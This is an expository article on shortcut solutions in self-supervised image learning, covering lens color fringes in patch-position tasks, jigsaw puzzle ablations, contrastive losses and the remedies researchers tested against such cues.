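# Shortcut solutions to pretext tasks in self-supervised learning

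## Pretext tasks and what counts as a shortcut

Self-supervised learning trains neural networks on unlabeled data. A program generates a question and its answer from each piece of data, and the network trains on these as if a person had supplied the labels. This is called a pretext task because researchers have no use for the answers. They hope that the network must learn something general about images, sound or text to answer correctly. They then reuse the network for a downstream task, such as finding objects in photographs, for which human labels are expensive.

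Networks often solve a pretext task by using a shortcut, an easily learned cue that lets them succeed without learning the features the task was designed to teach. *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Minderer, Bachem and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that must predict how far a photograph has been rotated. Logos and watermarks reveal the rotation, so the network can learn simple features of printed text and neglect the objects in the picture.

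### From unlabeled data to a downstream task

*A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Uelwer, Robine and colleagues, 2023) reduces self-supervision to two steps: create a target for each input, then use ordinary supervised learning to predict the target from the input. The target can be almost anything a program can compute. In rotation prediction, the program rotates each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network predicts the angle. In a jigsaw task, the program cuts the image into nine tiles and shuffles them, and the network predicts the permutation. In masked prediction, the program hides part of the input, and the network predicts the hidden part.

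Image research borrowed the word "pretext" from work on language, where models had learned useful word vectors by predicting the words around a given word. In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) designed a similar task for photographs. Their program cut out one patch at random and a second from one of the eight positions around it, and the network was trained to predict which position the second patch came from. They hypothesized that this requires knowledge of objects and their parts. For example, a network that recognizes a wheel and a car roof can easily place the roof above the wheel.

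The network in such a task consists of an encoder *f*, which turns an input *x* into a vector *f*(*x*) called the representation, and a smaller head *q*, which turns the representation into an answer. Training adjusts both to minimize the sum, over all the data, of a loss *L*(*q*(*f*(*x*)), *t*), where *t* is the automatically generated target. After this pretraining, researchers discard the head and keep the encoder.

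Researchers measure what the encoder has learned in two main ways. In linear evaluation, they freeze the encoder and train only a linear classifier on its representations, using downstream labels. Because the classifier is so simple, its accuracy mostly reflects the information already accessible in the representation. In fine-tuning, they start from the pretrained weights and train the whole network on the downstream task. Doersch and his coauthors fine-tuned their network to detect objects in Pascal VOC 2007, a benchmark with 20 kinds of object. It reached a mean average precision (a detection score out of 100) of 46.3, compared with 39.8 for the same architecture without pretraining and 54.2 for a network pretrained on human labels.

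Fine-tuning can hide a weak representation by improving it. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) compared a self-supervised encoder with one pretrained on human labels. On Birdsnap, a collection of bird photographs, the self-supervised encoder scored 48.4% in linear evaluation and the supervised one 56.4%. After fine-tuning, they scored 78.2% and 77.8%, but a network trained from random weights also reached 77.0%. The fine-tuned scores on that dataset therefore give very little information about pretraining.

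Linear evaluation misses information that a linear classifier cannot extract. In *LaBraM at Scale* (2026), researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Fudan University and Microsoft Research Asia tested 26 pretrained encoders for EEG, the recording of electrical activity in the brain. Switching from linear evaluation to fine-tuning reversed the ranking of 80 of the 325 pairs of encoders. Even with frozen features, average accuracy rose from 44.7% to 49.6% when the classifier received the features of every patch of signal separately instead of their average.

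Noroozi and Favaro (2016) ran intermediate tests in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles*. They froze the layers of their jigsaw network one after another and retrained the rest to classify photographs from ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million images in 1,000 categories. Accuracy was 34.6% with all five convolutional layers frozen and 45.3% when the fifth was also retrained. They took this as a sign that the fifth layer had begun to specialize in jigsaw puzzles.

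### Contrastive learning

Unlike the tasks above, contrastive learning does not have a fixed list of possible answers. This approach, which came to dominate the field around 2020, trains the encoder to pick out inputs that belong together. It relies on augmentation, a random change to an input such as cropping it or distorting its colors. Each augmented version is called a view. Two views of the same image form a positive pair, and views of two different images form a negative pair. The encoder should give similar representations to the two views in a positive pair and dissimilar ones to those in a negative pair.

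Chen and colleagues call their version SimCLR. It makes 2*N* views from a batch of *N* images. For any one view, the anchor, one other view is the positive and the remaining 2(*N* − 1) are negatives. A batch of 8,192 images therefore supplies 16,382 negatives for each positive pair. A small projection head maps each representation to a second vector, and the loss is computed on that vector. The researchers discard the head after pretraining.

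The usual loss is InfoNCE. Write *s*⁺ for the similarity between the anchor and the positive, and *s*ₖ for its similarity to the *k*-th of *K* negatives. In SimCLR these are cosine similarities, which run from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. The loss for one anchor is

$$\ell = -\log \frac{\exp(s^{+}/\tau)}{\exp(s^{+}/\tau) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp(s_k/\tau)}$$

where the temperature τ is a positive number that the researcher chooses. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the true partner among all *K* + 1 candidates, so InfoNCE is an ordinary classification loss for a multiple-choice question.

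If one positive has similarity 0.8, two negatives have similarities 0.3 and −0.2, and the temperature τ is 0.5, dividing by τ gives 1.6, 0.6 and −0.4. The exponentials are 4.953, 1.822 and 0.670, which sum to 7.445. The positive therefore gets a probability of 4.953/7.445, or 0.665, and the loss is −log 0.665, about 0.41. An encoder that gave every input the same vector would do no better than guessing. It would assign each candidate a probability of one third, so its loss would be log 3, about 1.10.

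A lower temperature exaggerates differences in similarity. With τ at 0.1, the same three similarities give the positive a probability of 0.993 and a loss of about 0.007. Easy negatives then contribute almost nothing, and training concentrates on the negatives that most resemble the anchor.

The loss depends only on the similarities. If one encoder produces similarities of 0.8, 0.3 and −0.2 because it has learned the shapes of dogs, and another produces the same values from the overall tint of the photographs, both receive a loss of 0.41.

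### Why pretext accuracy cannot settle the matter

Accuracy on a pretext task measures how many answers are correct, whatever features produced them, and a shortcut tends to raise it by giving the network one more cue. Noroozi and Favaro showed this with jigsaw puzzles. They normally left a random gap between neighboring tiles so that the network could not match edges across the cut. Removing the gap raised the share of puzzles solved from 88% to 98%, but lowered the network's later score in object detection from 52.6 to 47.7.

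Low accuracy on a pretext task can accompany either better or worse features. Noroozi and Favaro also varied the set of permutations the network had to choose from. With six permutations, it solved 99% of puzzles and reached 49.7 in detection. With 1,000 permutations that differed strongly from one another, puzzle accuracy dropped to 71% and detection rose to 53.2. With 1,000 permutations that resembled one another, puzzle accuracy fell to 54% and detection to 50.2. Many of those puzzles were ambiguous, for instance when two permutations differed only in the places of two similar-looking tiles. The patch-position network of Doersch and colleagues learned useful features even though it answered correctly only about 40% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Humans did about as well as the network.

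Contrastive accuracy, the share of cases in which the model picks the right partner, can also rise while linear evaluation falls. With cosine similarity and a temperature of 0.1, SimCLR reached a contrastive accuracy of 87.8% and a linear evaluation score of 64.4% on ImageNet. When Chen and colleagues replaced cosine similarity with an unnormalized dot product, contrastive accuracy rose to 92.1% but linear evaluation fell to 57.0%. Keeping cosine similarity but raising the temperature to 1 lowered both, to 59.1% and 58.0%.

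The pretraining loss is also an unreliable guide to an encoder's quality. *Towards Early Prediction of Self-Supervised Speech Model Performance* (2025) explains why for masked audio. Hiding more of a recording raises the loss because the model has less to go on, but the model learns more about the statistics of speech from the harder task. When very little is hidden, the loss is low because the model only has to imitate the function that generates the targets, which amounts to a single linear projection. This argument is theoretical and compares runs with different tasks. *LaBraM at Scale* reports measurements showing that an encoder can get worse as its loss falls even within a single run, where the task stays the same. Between epochs 29 and 49, the loss of one EEG encoder fell from 6.214 to 6.079, while its average accuracy on 23 downstream tasks after fine-tuning fell from 59.05% to 57.07%.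 Another encoder lost more than a point in linear evaluation as its loss improved. The paper does not trace the decline to any particular cue, so it may have nothing to do with shortcuts.

Balestriero and LeCun (2025) report an exception in *LeJEPA*. Their method trains the encoder to predict one view's representation from another's, and adds a term that pushes the representations toward an evenly spread Gaussian distribution. Across runs, the rank correlation between training loss and linear evaluation accuracy was about 85%, and it rose to nearly 99% after they rescaled the loss to account for the weight of the added term. A correlation this high makes the loss useful for choosing among training settings without labels. But the settings they list as varied are ones like learning rate, weight decay and training length. If the views offer a shortcut, every run could use it and the correlation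 could still be high.

Researchers therefore need evidence from outside the pretext task to identify a shortcut. They can follow the example of the jigsaw gap by changing one cue, leaving the other defenses in place, and comparing downstream scores.

### Two definitions of a shortcut

Researchers who judge shortcuts by downstream scores can still disagree, because whether a solution counts as a shortcut may depend on the downstream task. Doersch and colleagues, who raised the problem for images, described "trivial" shortcuts that let a network avoid extracting the information its designers wanted, in their case high-level semantics. By that description, what counts as a shortcut depends on the designers' intentions. Later authors tried to define shortcuts more exactly but took opposite approaches.

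Noroozi and Favaro define a shortcut as a solution that uses information helpful for the pretext task but not for the target task, such as object detection. For example, the color fringes that a camera lens leaves near the border of a photograph reveal where a tile came from but don't help the network recognize a dog. This definition is testable because, once a researcher has named the target task, removing the cue should not hurt performance on that task and may improve it. However, it also means that whether a solution is a shortcut depends on the target task. Lens fringes would be legitimate evidence if the target task were to identify the lens.

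Minderer and colleagues object that in practice nobody knows the target task in advance. People pretrain an encoder once and use it for many purposes, and any cue could be needed for some task, as a watermark is for detecting watermarks. Minderer and colleagues therefore define shortcuts by the pretext task alone, as easily learned features that predict the pretext label and allow the network to stop learning once it has found them. Under this definition, a dog's eyes can be a shortcut because they make it easy to see which way up the picture is, even though they are also useful for recognizing dogs. Noroozi and Favaro's definition would exclude them whenever the target task is to classify animals.

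The choice of definition affects the remedy. If a cue is useless by definition, it makes sense to remove it from the training data, but removing it is risky if it may be useful later. Minderer and his coauthors train a second network to alter images to make the pretext task harder, but they also show the encoder unaltered images. For downstream use, they join the representations of both versions.

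A test by Chen and colleagues suggests that the worry about lost information is justified. They added rotation to SimCLR's augmentations, which trains the model to ignore orientation, and then trained small networks to predict the rotation from the model's representations. Accuracy was 67.6% using the encoder's representation, but only 25.6% using the output of the projection head, where the loss applies. Guessing gives 25%, so pretraining had removed nearly all trace of orientation from that layer. A downstream task may well need an object's orientation or color.

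Minderer and colleagues' definition also has a drawback: it covers both harmful and harmless cues, so researchers cannot use it to decide whether a given shortcut is worth removing. To show that their method helps, they too had to choose downstream tasks, which were classifying objects in ImageNet and scenes in Places205. The two camps therefore measure much the same thing in experiments, but they disagree about what to do with a cue when the downstream task has not yet been chosen.

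A shortcut is also distinct from collapse, in which the encoder gives all inputs nearly the same representation. An encoder that relies on a shortcut still tells inputs apart, but by an unwanted cue. Balestriero and LeCun, however, call collapse a "shortcut solution". Doersch and colleagues had both problems and needed a different fix for each. To prevent shortcuts, they left gaps between patches and changed the colors. When their network began to give the same uniform prediction for every pair of patches, they added batch normalization, which forces a network's activations to vary from one example to the next.

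## Predicting patch position from lens color fringes

Doersch and colleagues foresaw and blocked several shortcuts when they designed their patch-position task, but they missed the faint colored fringes that camera lenses leave in photographs. The network learned to use these fringes to locate a patch within the picture.

### The eight-way task and its planned defenses

The network receives two square patches from one photograph, each 96 pixels wide, and predicts which of eight possible positions the second occupies relative to the first. Two copies of the same encoder process the patches separately, and only the last two layers combine them. Doersch and colleagues wanted an encoder that describes single patches well, so they designed the network to do most of its processing on each patch separately.

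They had considered a different task, modeled on work with text in which a model learns to tell a real snippet from one with a word swapped for a random one. The image version would be to spot a patch from another photograph. They rejected this because differences in lighting and color would be enough to identify the patch. Two patches from the same photograph share their lighting and color, so the network needs other information to work out their relative position.

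Patches that touch would also be easy to place, because the network could match a line or texture that continues from one to the other. Doersch and colleagues therefore left a gap of 48 pixels, half the width of a patch. A long straight line can cross even that gap, so they also shifted each patch at random by up to 7 pixels in each direction. The gap between neighbors therefore varies from 34 to 62 pixels.

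The random shift, or jitter, may have done more harm than good. Mundhenk, Ho and Chen (2017), in *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning*, point out that a convolutional network can recognize a pattern wherever it lies in a patch, so small shifts may not stop it from matching lines. But the shifts do make it harder to learn how far apart the parts of an object are. Moving all the patches from a photograph by the same amount, which keeps the gap constant, raised average accuracy in classifying birds and cars from 72.55% to 73.06%.

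### How a lens reveals a patch's position

Glass bends light of different wavelengths by different amounts, so a lens magnifies some colors slightly more than others, an effect called transverse chromatic aberration. As Van Hoorick and Vondrick (2020) explain in *Dissecting Image Crops*, lens makers commonly combine pieces of glass so that two colors, such as red and blue, line up. This usually leaves green misaligned, with the green channel slightly smaller than the other two. A bright object then has a thin green fringe on the side nearer the center of the picture and a magenta (red and blue) fringe on the far side.

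Suppose the green channel is smaller than the red and blue channels by a fraction ε. With positions measured from the center of the picture, a detail at **p** in the red and blue channels appears at (1 − ε)**p** in the green channel, a displacement of **d** = −ε**p**. The displacement points toward the center and grows with distance from it. If ε is 0.002, a detail 300 pixels from the center in red and blue appears 0.6 pixels closer to the center in green.

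Two patches from the same photograph share the same ε, so their displacements satisfy

$$\mathbf{d}_1 - \mathbf{d}_2 = \varepsilon\,(\mathbf{p}_2 - \mathbf{p}_1)$$

The right-hand side points from the first patch to the second, which is what the network has to predict. As long as green is the smaller channel, a network can solve the task without recognizing anything in either patch or estimating how strong the aberration is. The gap and the jitter don't prevent this because each patch contains its own fringes.

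Doersch and colleagues noticed the problem when they took random patches and looked up their nearest neighbors, the patches to which their encoder gave the most similar representations. Some of the neighbors had quite different content from the original patch but came from the same position in their own photographs and had similar color fringes.

They trained a network to predict the coordinates of a single patch. Its overall accuracy was not very high, but on the best 10% of images its root-mean-square error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the center. After they removed the difference between green and magenta from the photographs, the error on the best 10% rose to 0.321, which eliminated a little over half of the network's advantage over guessing. Selecting the best images after the fact makes any predictor look better, so luck may explain part of that advantage. The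 rise in error is stronger evidence that the network used color fringes, because the change in color was almost invisible to people.

### Projection and color dropping

Doersch and colleagues call this correction "projection". It treats each pixel as a row vector **p** = (R, G, B) and removes the part along the line from magenta to green. That line has direction **a** = [−1, 2, −1], since adding **a** to a pixel raises green and lowers red and blue.

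Suppose the corrected pixel is **p** − *ca*, for some number *c*. For nothing to remain along *a*, the product of the corrected pixel with *a* must be zero, which requires *c* = (**p***a*ᵀ)/(*aa*ᵀ). Substituting this value gives **p***B*, where

$$B = I - \frac{a^{\top}a}{a\,a^{\top}} = \frac{1}{6}\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 2 & -1 \\ 2 & 2 & 2 \\ -1 & 2 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The denominator *aa*ᵀ is a single number, 1 + 4 + 1 = 6, whereas *a*ᵀ*a* is a three-by-three matrix.

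For a greenish pixel of (100, 160, 100), the product with *a* is −100 + 320 − 100 = 120, so *c* is 120/6 = 20. Subtracting 20*a* = (−20, 40, −20) gives (120, 120, 120), a neutral gray. A magenta pixel of (160, 100, 160) also turns gray, at (140, 140, 140). Other colors stay largely intact because the difference between red and blue doesn't change. For example, a reddish-brown pixel of (180, 90, 60) becomes (170, 110, 50). The new green value is always the average of the three old values, so each pixel keeps two independent values instead of three.

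Projection turns green and magenta fringes gray, but they still differ in brightness. At a sharp edge between black and white, a pure green fringe of (0, 255, 0) becomes (85, 85, 85), while a pure magenta fringe of (255, 0, 255) becomes (170, 170, 170). This difference may be one reason the coordinate network still did better than chance after the correction. The network could also have used regularities in what people photograph, such as the sky usually being at the top.

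The second remedy, color dropping, keeps one randomly chosen color channel in each patch and replaces the other two with noise whose standard deviation is about a hundredth of the remaining channel's. A fringe is a misalignment between channels, so it cannot appear in a single channel. However, the network also cannot learn how colors occur together.

### Effects on downstream tasks

With these corrections, the network placed 38.4% of patch pairs correctly on photographs from Pascal VOC 2007. Doersch and colleagues expected patches from inside objects to be easier, but accuracy on those was only 39.2%, so the network was almost as sensitive to the layout of the rest of the scene as it was to objects. Accuracy was higher for patches from cars, at 45.6%.

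The network pretrained with color dropping got the detection score of 46.3 mentioned earlier. The one pretrained with projection scored 45.7, also well above the 39.8 for training from scratch. The 0.6 gap is not a good reason to prefer color dropping, because it depends on a single category, sofas, where color dropping scored 42.6 and projection scored 28.4. Without sofas, projection would have the higher average.

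The comparison has no network pretrained on uncorrected photographs, so it shows that the task is useful once the colors have been treated, but not how much the fringes would have reduced that usefulness. The coordinate test cannot show this either, because fringes are strong in some photographs and invisible in others. A network could exploit them where they occur and still learn about objects from the remaining pictures.

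Later work, starting with Noroozi and Favaro's experiment on jigsaw puzzles, gives some idea of how much the shortcut hurts performance. *Representation Learning by Learning to Count* (Noroozi, Pirsiavash and Favaro, 2017) used a different pretext task, in which a network's outputs for the four quarters of a photograph had to add up to its output for the whole, as they would if each output counted something in the picture. The network scored 48.2 in detection after pretraining on color photographs, 50.4 after grayscale photographs and 51.4 after a mixture of both. These scores are consistent with a shortcut that lowers detection by two or three points, but converting photographs to gray changes much more than their color fringes.

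The method used to hide the fringes can also affect results. In *Multi-task Self-Supervised Visual Learning*, Doersch and Zisserman (2017) repeated the patch task with a much deeper network and compared color dropping with grayscale input. Grayscale raised top-five accuracy in linear evaluation on ImageNet from 59.21% to 62.33%, but the object detection score after fine-tuning fell from 66.75 to 66.15. Doersch and Zisserman attribute the ImageNet improvement to replacing the two noisy channels with copies of the gray image.

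They had tried grayscale for another reason. They were training one network on several pretext tasks at once, and only the patch task had noise in two of its channels, added to block the color-fringe shortcut. The network could use that noise to identify the task and then represent only what that task required.

### Blurring color instead of removing it

Mundhenk and colleagues looked for a remedy that kept most of the color. They objected that color dropping prevents a network from learning patterns that involve several colors, which matter for tasks such as telling bird species apart. Their alternative, chroma blurring, relies on people being much less sensitive to fine detail in color than in brightness.

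The method converts a photograph to the Lab color space, which stores lightness in one channel (L) and color in two others (a and b). It replaces each value in the a and b channels with the average over a 13-by-13-pixel square, leaves lightness unchanged and converts the result back to red, green and blue. The square is about twice as wide as the first-layer filters of the network the method was designed for, so a thin fringe blends into its surroundings. In one example, a green fringe on the head of a goldfish takes on the color of the fish. Strong colors can fade or bleed across edges, but the blurred photographs are often hard to tell from the originals.

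They also pretrained one network with no color treatment, the comparison that was missing in 2015. They fine-tuned each network to classify bird species and car models, and averaged accuracy over three runs. The last column gives results for a version with several other improvements, including a third patch and rotated photographs.

| Color treatment | Birds | Cars | Average | Average with the other improvements |
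|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.04% | 80.21% | 72.62% | 75.96% |
| Color dropping | 62.36% | 79.70% | 71.03% | 74.33% |
| Chroma blurring | 65.17% | 80.95% | 73.06% | 76.00% |

Color dropping gave worse results than leaving the shortcut in place. The loss was largest for birds, as Mundhenk and colleagues expected, but they were puzzled that color dropping did not help with cars either. Chroma blurring beat no treatment by only 0.44 points. Fine-tuning can hide differences in pretraining, but some remained here. Without pretraining, the average was 57.67%, about 15 points lower than with it.

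The fringes therefore seem to have harmed this network's performance very little. Chroma blurring gives a better estimate of their effect than color dropping because it removes less useful information. The estimate is still imperfect because blurring also destroys some real color detail, which could offset part of the benefit of removing the fringes.

With the other improvements in place, the benefit of chroma blurring fell to just 0.04 points. Mundhenk and colleagues think this is because they had also begun turning some photographs upside down and requiring the network to report the orientation as well as the arrangement of the patches. Fringes are symmetric around the center of the picture, so they look the same after a half turn and the network cannot use them to tell which way up the picture is. They estimate that a network relying on fringes alone would be wrong half the time, or three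 quarters of the time with four possible rotations.

Rotating the photographs without training the network to predict their orientation did not improve average accuracy, which stayed at 75.04%. Training it to predict orientation raised accuracy to 76.56%. This could be because the network had to use something other than fringes, or because learning to recognize orientation teaches it more about objects. Some filters in its first layer still responded to fringes, so Mundhenk and colleagues consider rotation only a partial solution.

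### Using the fringes to detect cropped photographs

Sometimes a researcher wants to know a patch's position on the lens. Van Hoorick and Vondrick used it to detect whether someone had cropped a photograph, for example to remove a person from a news picture. In this task, the fringes are not a shortcut by Noroozi and Favaro's definition.

They divided each of about 700,000 photographs from Flickr into a four-by-four grid and trained a network to predict which of the 16 cells a patch came from. The network was right about 21% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing. It was most confident about patches with many edges, often with visible fringes, and least confident about smooth or blurry ones.

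Van Hoorick and Vondrick then exaggerated the usual aberration by shrinking the green channel of the test photographs slightly toward the center, and the network located patches considerably more accurately. Doersch's group had already shown that weakening the fringes makes position harder to predict. Together, the two results leave little doubt that networks use the fringes.

Cropping breaks the normal match between a patch's place in the picture and its place on the lens. If someone cuts away the left half of a photograph, the patches at the new left edge have fringes typical of the center of the lens. The full crop detector combines the patch network with a second network that takes a small version of the whole picture as input and can detect odd compositions, such as a face cut in half. In a test where half the photographs had been cropped, the patch network alone was right 77% of the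 time, the whole-picture network 79% and the combination 86%. Sixteen people who judged 100 of the photographs were right 67% of the time. On pictures of smooth surfaces such as white walls, which have few edges where fringes can appear, the patch network was right only 55% of the time.

The crop detector could also learn shortcuts. A cropped photograph has fewer pixels, so it needs less shrinking to reach the standard size, and shrinking leaves traces that a network can detect. Van Hoorick and Vondrick disguised these traces by resizing every photograph several times at random. As a check, they tested the whole-picture network on uncropped photographs resized to the dimensions of a crop. Its accuracy fell to 50%, the level of guessing, so it was no longer relying on the original size.

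Converting photographs to gray does not fully hide where a patch came from, because color is only one clue to its position. When Van Hoorick and Vondrick removed all color from the test photographs, the network's accuracy in locating patches fell from 21% to 15%, still more than twice the accuracy of random guessing. Another clue is vignetting, the slight darkening of a photograph toward its corners, and exaggerating it made patches easier to locate. Van Hoorick and Vondrick expect contrastive encoders to pick up some of the same clues, because contrastive learning also trains on crops.

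## Jigsaw puzzles and the measured cost of each shortcut

Noroozi and Favaro designed their jigsaw task to block four shortcuts, then removed three of the defenses one at a time. After each removal, they measured puzzle accuracy and later performance in object detection. Doersch and colleagues had not made this comparison for their patch-position task.

### Nine tiles processed separately

The program crops a square from a photograph, divides it into a three-by-three grid and takes a 64-pixel tile from a random spot in each cell. It shuffles the nine tiles according to a permutation from a fixed list, and the network must predict the permutation's number on the list. Noroozi and Favaro argue that using nine tiles makes the task less ambiguous than using two patches. Two patches may fit together in several plausible ways, but each place in a puzzle holds only one tile, so placing the easy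 tiles narrows the choices for the others.

The simplest design feeds the network all nine tiles at once, stacked as 27 color channels. Noroozi and Favaro rejected it because such a network tends to compare low-level textures across tiles. Their context-free network instead runs each tile through a copy of the same encoder, which reduces it to 512 numbers. Only the last layers combine the nine sets of numbers and predict a permutation. No early filter can span two tiles, so the encoder's output has to contain enough information about each tile for the last layers to determine where it belongs.

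This separation reduces accuracy only slightly. When Noroozi and Favaro trained the context-free network on human labels, it classified 57.1% of ImageNet photographs correctly. AlexNet, the network they based it on, scored 57.4% with more than twice as many parameters.

They also checked whether features for recognizing objects help solve puzzles. They took an AlexNet trained on labels, froze its early layers and retrained the rest on puzzles. It solved 83% of them with four convolutional layers frozen and 74% with all five frozen, compared with 88% for the network trained on puzzles from the start. A network can therefore solve most puzzles with the kind of features the task was meant to teach. It may still learn easier features, because the last layers can compare simple descriptions of the tiles, such as their average brightness.

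### Four shortcuts and their defenses

The absolute-position shortcut arises when a network sees only one puzzle from each photograph. Write *F*ᵢ for the features of tile *i* and *L*ᵢ for its position in the puzzle. The probability of an arrangement should depend on all nine tiles together, but the network could learn a fixed position for each tile. The probability then splits into one independent term per tile:

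$$p(L_1,\dots,L_9 \mid F_1,\dots,F_9) = \prod_{i=1}^{9} p(L_i \mid F_i)$$

For example, if a particular dog's ear always appeared in position 7 during training, the network might learn to put it there without learning anything about how an ear relates to the rest of a dog.

To prevent this, Noroozi and Favaro showed the network an average of 69 puzzles from each photograph, using permutations that differ strongly from one another. The ear then appears all over the grid. If each tile appears equally often in all nine positions, every term in the product is 1/9, whatever the tile contains. All arrangements are then equally likely, and a network that relies on the product does no better than chance, which is 1% with 100 permutations.

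However, a tile may also reveal its position in the original photograph, and shuffling does not remove that information. One such cue is chromatic aberration, the color fringes produced by the lens. Noroozi and Favaro counter this with color jitter, which shifts each tile's color channels against one another by small random amounts.

The other two shortcuts involve comparing tiles. Neighboring tiles tend to have similar brightness and contrast, so the network could use these statistics to group them. Normalization removes the differences by subtracting each tile's mean from its pixels and dividing the results by the tile's standard deviation. Suppose a tile of sky has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 10, while a tile of grass has a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 40. After normalization, both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but the pattern within each tile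 remains.

The network could also match lines that continue from one tile to the next. Taking each tile from a random spot in its cell leaves a gap between neighboring tiles that varies from puzzle to puzzle. Noroozi and Favaro give the average gap as 11 pixels in one part of their paper and 21 in another, which correspond to cells of 75 and 85 pixels. Neighboring tiles can occasionally touch with either cell size.

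### Removing one defense at a time

The ablation, an experiment that removes one component at a time, covers three of the four defenses. It includes no test with a single puzzle per photograph, so the harm done by the absolute-position shortcut remains unknown.

| Defense removed | Puzzle accuracy | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 52.6 |
| Gap between tiles | 98% | 47.7 |
| Per-tile normalization | 90% | 43.5 |
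| Color jitter | 89% | 51.1 |

Removing each safeguard against shortcuts made the puzzles easier and the features worse. Once the network can confidently solve a puzzle by a shortcut, the loss is close to zero, so training on that puzzle changes the network very little and it is less likely to learn about the parts of objects.

The rise in puzzle accuracy poorly predicted the harm to detection. Removing the gap raised puzzle accuracy by 10 points and lowered detection performance by 4.9 points, while removing normalization raised puzzle accuracy by only 2 points and lowered detection performance by 9.1. One possible reason is that the rise reflects only newly solved puzzles, not those the network could already solve but now solves in a different way. Suppose object parts alone would solve 88 of 100 puzzles, and brightness alone would solve 80, including 78 of those 88. With both cues, accuracy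 rises by just 2 points, to 90%, but the network now needs object parts for only 10 puzzles.

The kind of cue may matter too. To match edges, a network must represent lines and where they meet the border of a tile, which could help somewhat in detecting objects. Average brightness is much less informative. The ablation can't separate these two explanations.

The normalization result also qualifies one of Noroozi and Favaro's arguments for the task. They expected the network to ignore colors and textures that the tiles share, because these do not help to place a tile. This is true of a color that is the same everywhere, but brightness and texture often change gradually across a photograph, so how similar two tiles are can reveal whether they were neighbors.

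A detection score of 43.5 is hardly better than the 43.3 that *Iterative Reorganization with Weak Spatial Constraints* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2018) lists for an AlexNet trained on the detection task from scratch. But an earlier version of Noroozi and Favaro's paper mentions no per-tile normalization and still reports a detection score of 51.8 with 100 permutations. How much leaving out normalization lowers the score may therefore depend on other details of training.

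Noroozi and Favaro say in their introduction that there is no need to handle chromatic aberration, but their later ablation shows a gain of 1.5 points from doing so. They made the same claim in the earlier version of the paper, for which they trained on color photographs without dropping any colors. Their network scored 51.8 then, above the 46.6 they quote for the patch-position network, so their method did not need color treatment to work well. The 1.5-point gain is small compared with those from the other two defenses, which fits the modest effect that Mundhenk and colleagues found when they blurred the fringes.

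### Defenses that make puzzles much harder

Wei and colleagues tried another defense against edge matching, flipping each tile left to right with a probability of 50%. They also allowed all 362,880 possible arrangements of nine tiles, so random guessing would succeed 0.0003% of the time. With flipping, an AlexNet solved 3.4% of the puzzles, down from 32.2% without it. After fine-tuning, however, the network trained with flipping scored higher at classifying photographs (68.1 versus 66.6) and almost the same at detection (51.9 versus 51.8).

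Wei and colleagues attribute the improvement to the network relying less on continuity between pixels. Flipping also destroys legitimate evidence, such as which way a dog's head is facing, so some of the lost accuracy must come from puzzles that became harder. The drop therefore does not show that the network had solved most of the original puzzles by a shortcut. The experiment still shows that a network can fail at nearly every puzzle yet learn features as good as those of a network that solves far more of them.

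Similar puzzle accuracy does not guarantee similar features either. *Revisiting Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (Kolesnikov, Zhai and Beyer, 2019) kept the gap and normalization and converted two thirds of tiles to gray. It compared variants of ResNet50, a deeper network than AlexNet, that performed similarly on the pretext task. After jigsaw pretraining, three of these variants scored 42.2%, 38.4% and 32.5% in linear evaluation on ImageNet. All three had the same defenses, so a difference in downstream scores does not by itself show that a network used a shortcut.

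These defenses also cover only cues that researchers had thought of. *Learning Visual Representations for Transfer Learning by Suppressing Texture* (2020) describes pretraining on photographs that a program had redrawn in artistic styles. With both jigsaw puzzles and a contrastive method, training progress quickly leveled off and the features transferred poorly. The paper's hypothesis is that the program left regular textures in the pictures and the networks used them to solve the tasks. This would explain why a change meant to discourage reliance on texture could have the opposite effect. Minderer and colleagues trained a network to find and disrupt shortcut cues automatically for tasks including jigsaw puzzles.

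### Choosing the permutations

Noroozi and Favaro conclude that a good pretext task is "neither simple nor ambiguous". They base this on experiments that varied the list of permutations, which changes the difficulty of the puzzles without changing the tiles.

Noroozi and Favaro measure the difference between two permutations by the Hamming distance, which is the number of positions that hold different tiles. To build a list of very different permutations, they start with a random one and repeatedly add the one with the greatest total distance from those already chosen. Choosing the smallest distance each time instead gives a list of near duplicates.

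| List of permutations | Puzzle accuracy | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 99% | 49.7 |
| 100, very different | 88% | 52.6 |
| 1,000, very different | 71% | 53.2 |
| 1,000, similar | 54% | 50.2 |

The scores fit the conclusion. With six permutations, the network may identify the right one from only a tile or two. With 1,000 similar permutations, many puzzles have no clear answer. Between these extremes, difficulty matters much less. Going from 100 to 1,000 very different permutations lowers puzzle accuracy by 17 points but raises detection by only 0.6.

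Higher pretext accuracy can come with better or worse detection, depending on why accuracy is higher. Of the two lists of 1,000, the one with higher puzzle accuracy also gives better detection, because its puzzles are less ambiguous. In the ablation, accuracy rose because the network had gained a shortcut, and detection got worse.

Wei and colleagues dispute the role of ambiguity. Their method worked best with all 362,880 permutations, including every pair of near duplicates, and slightly worse with 1% or 10% of them. They suggest that longer lists of permutations had hurt earlier networks because the final classifier became too large. Such a classifier needs separate weights for every permutation, so with an input of 4,096 numbers it needs about 4.1 million weights for 1,000 permutations and about 1.5 billion for all of them. Their method scores each tile's position and the relations between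 pairs of tiles, so its size doesn't depend on the number of permutations.

The two lists of 1,000 need the same number of weights, so classifier size cannot explain the difference between their results. A better explanation may be how each method treats a nearly correct answer. Noroozi and Favaro's network chooses one permutation, and the loss treats every wrong choice as equally wrong, even if only two tiles are swapped. Wei and colleagues' network makes a separate prediction for each tile, so confusing two patches of sky doesn't necessarily affect what it learns from the other seven tiles. On this reading, ambiguity does the most harm when a task treats partly correct answers as entirely wrong.

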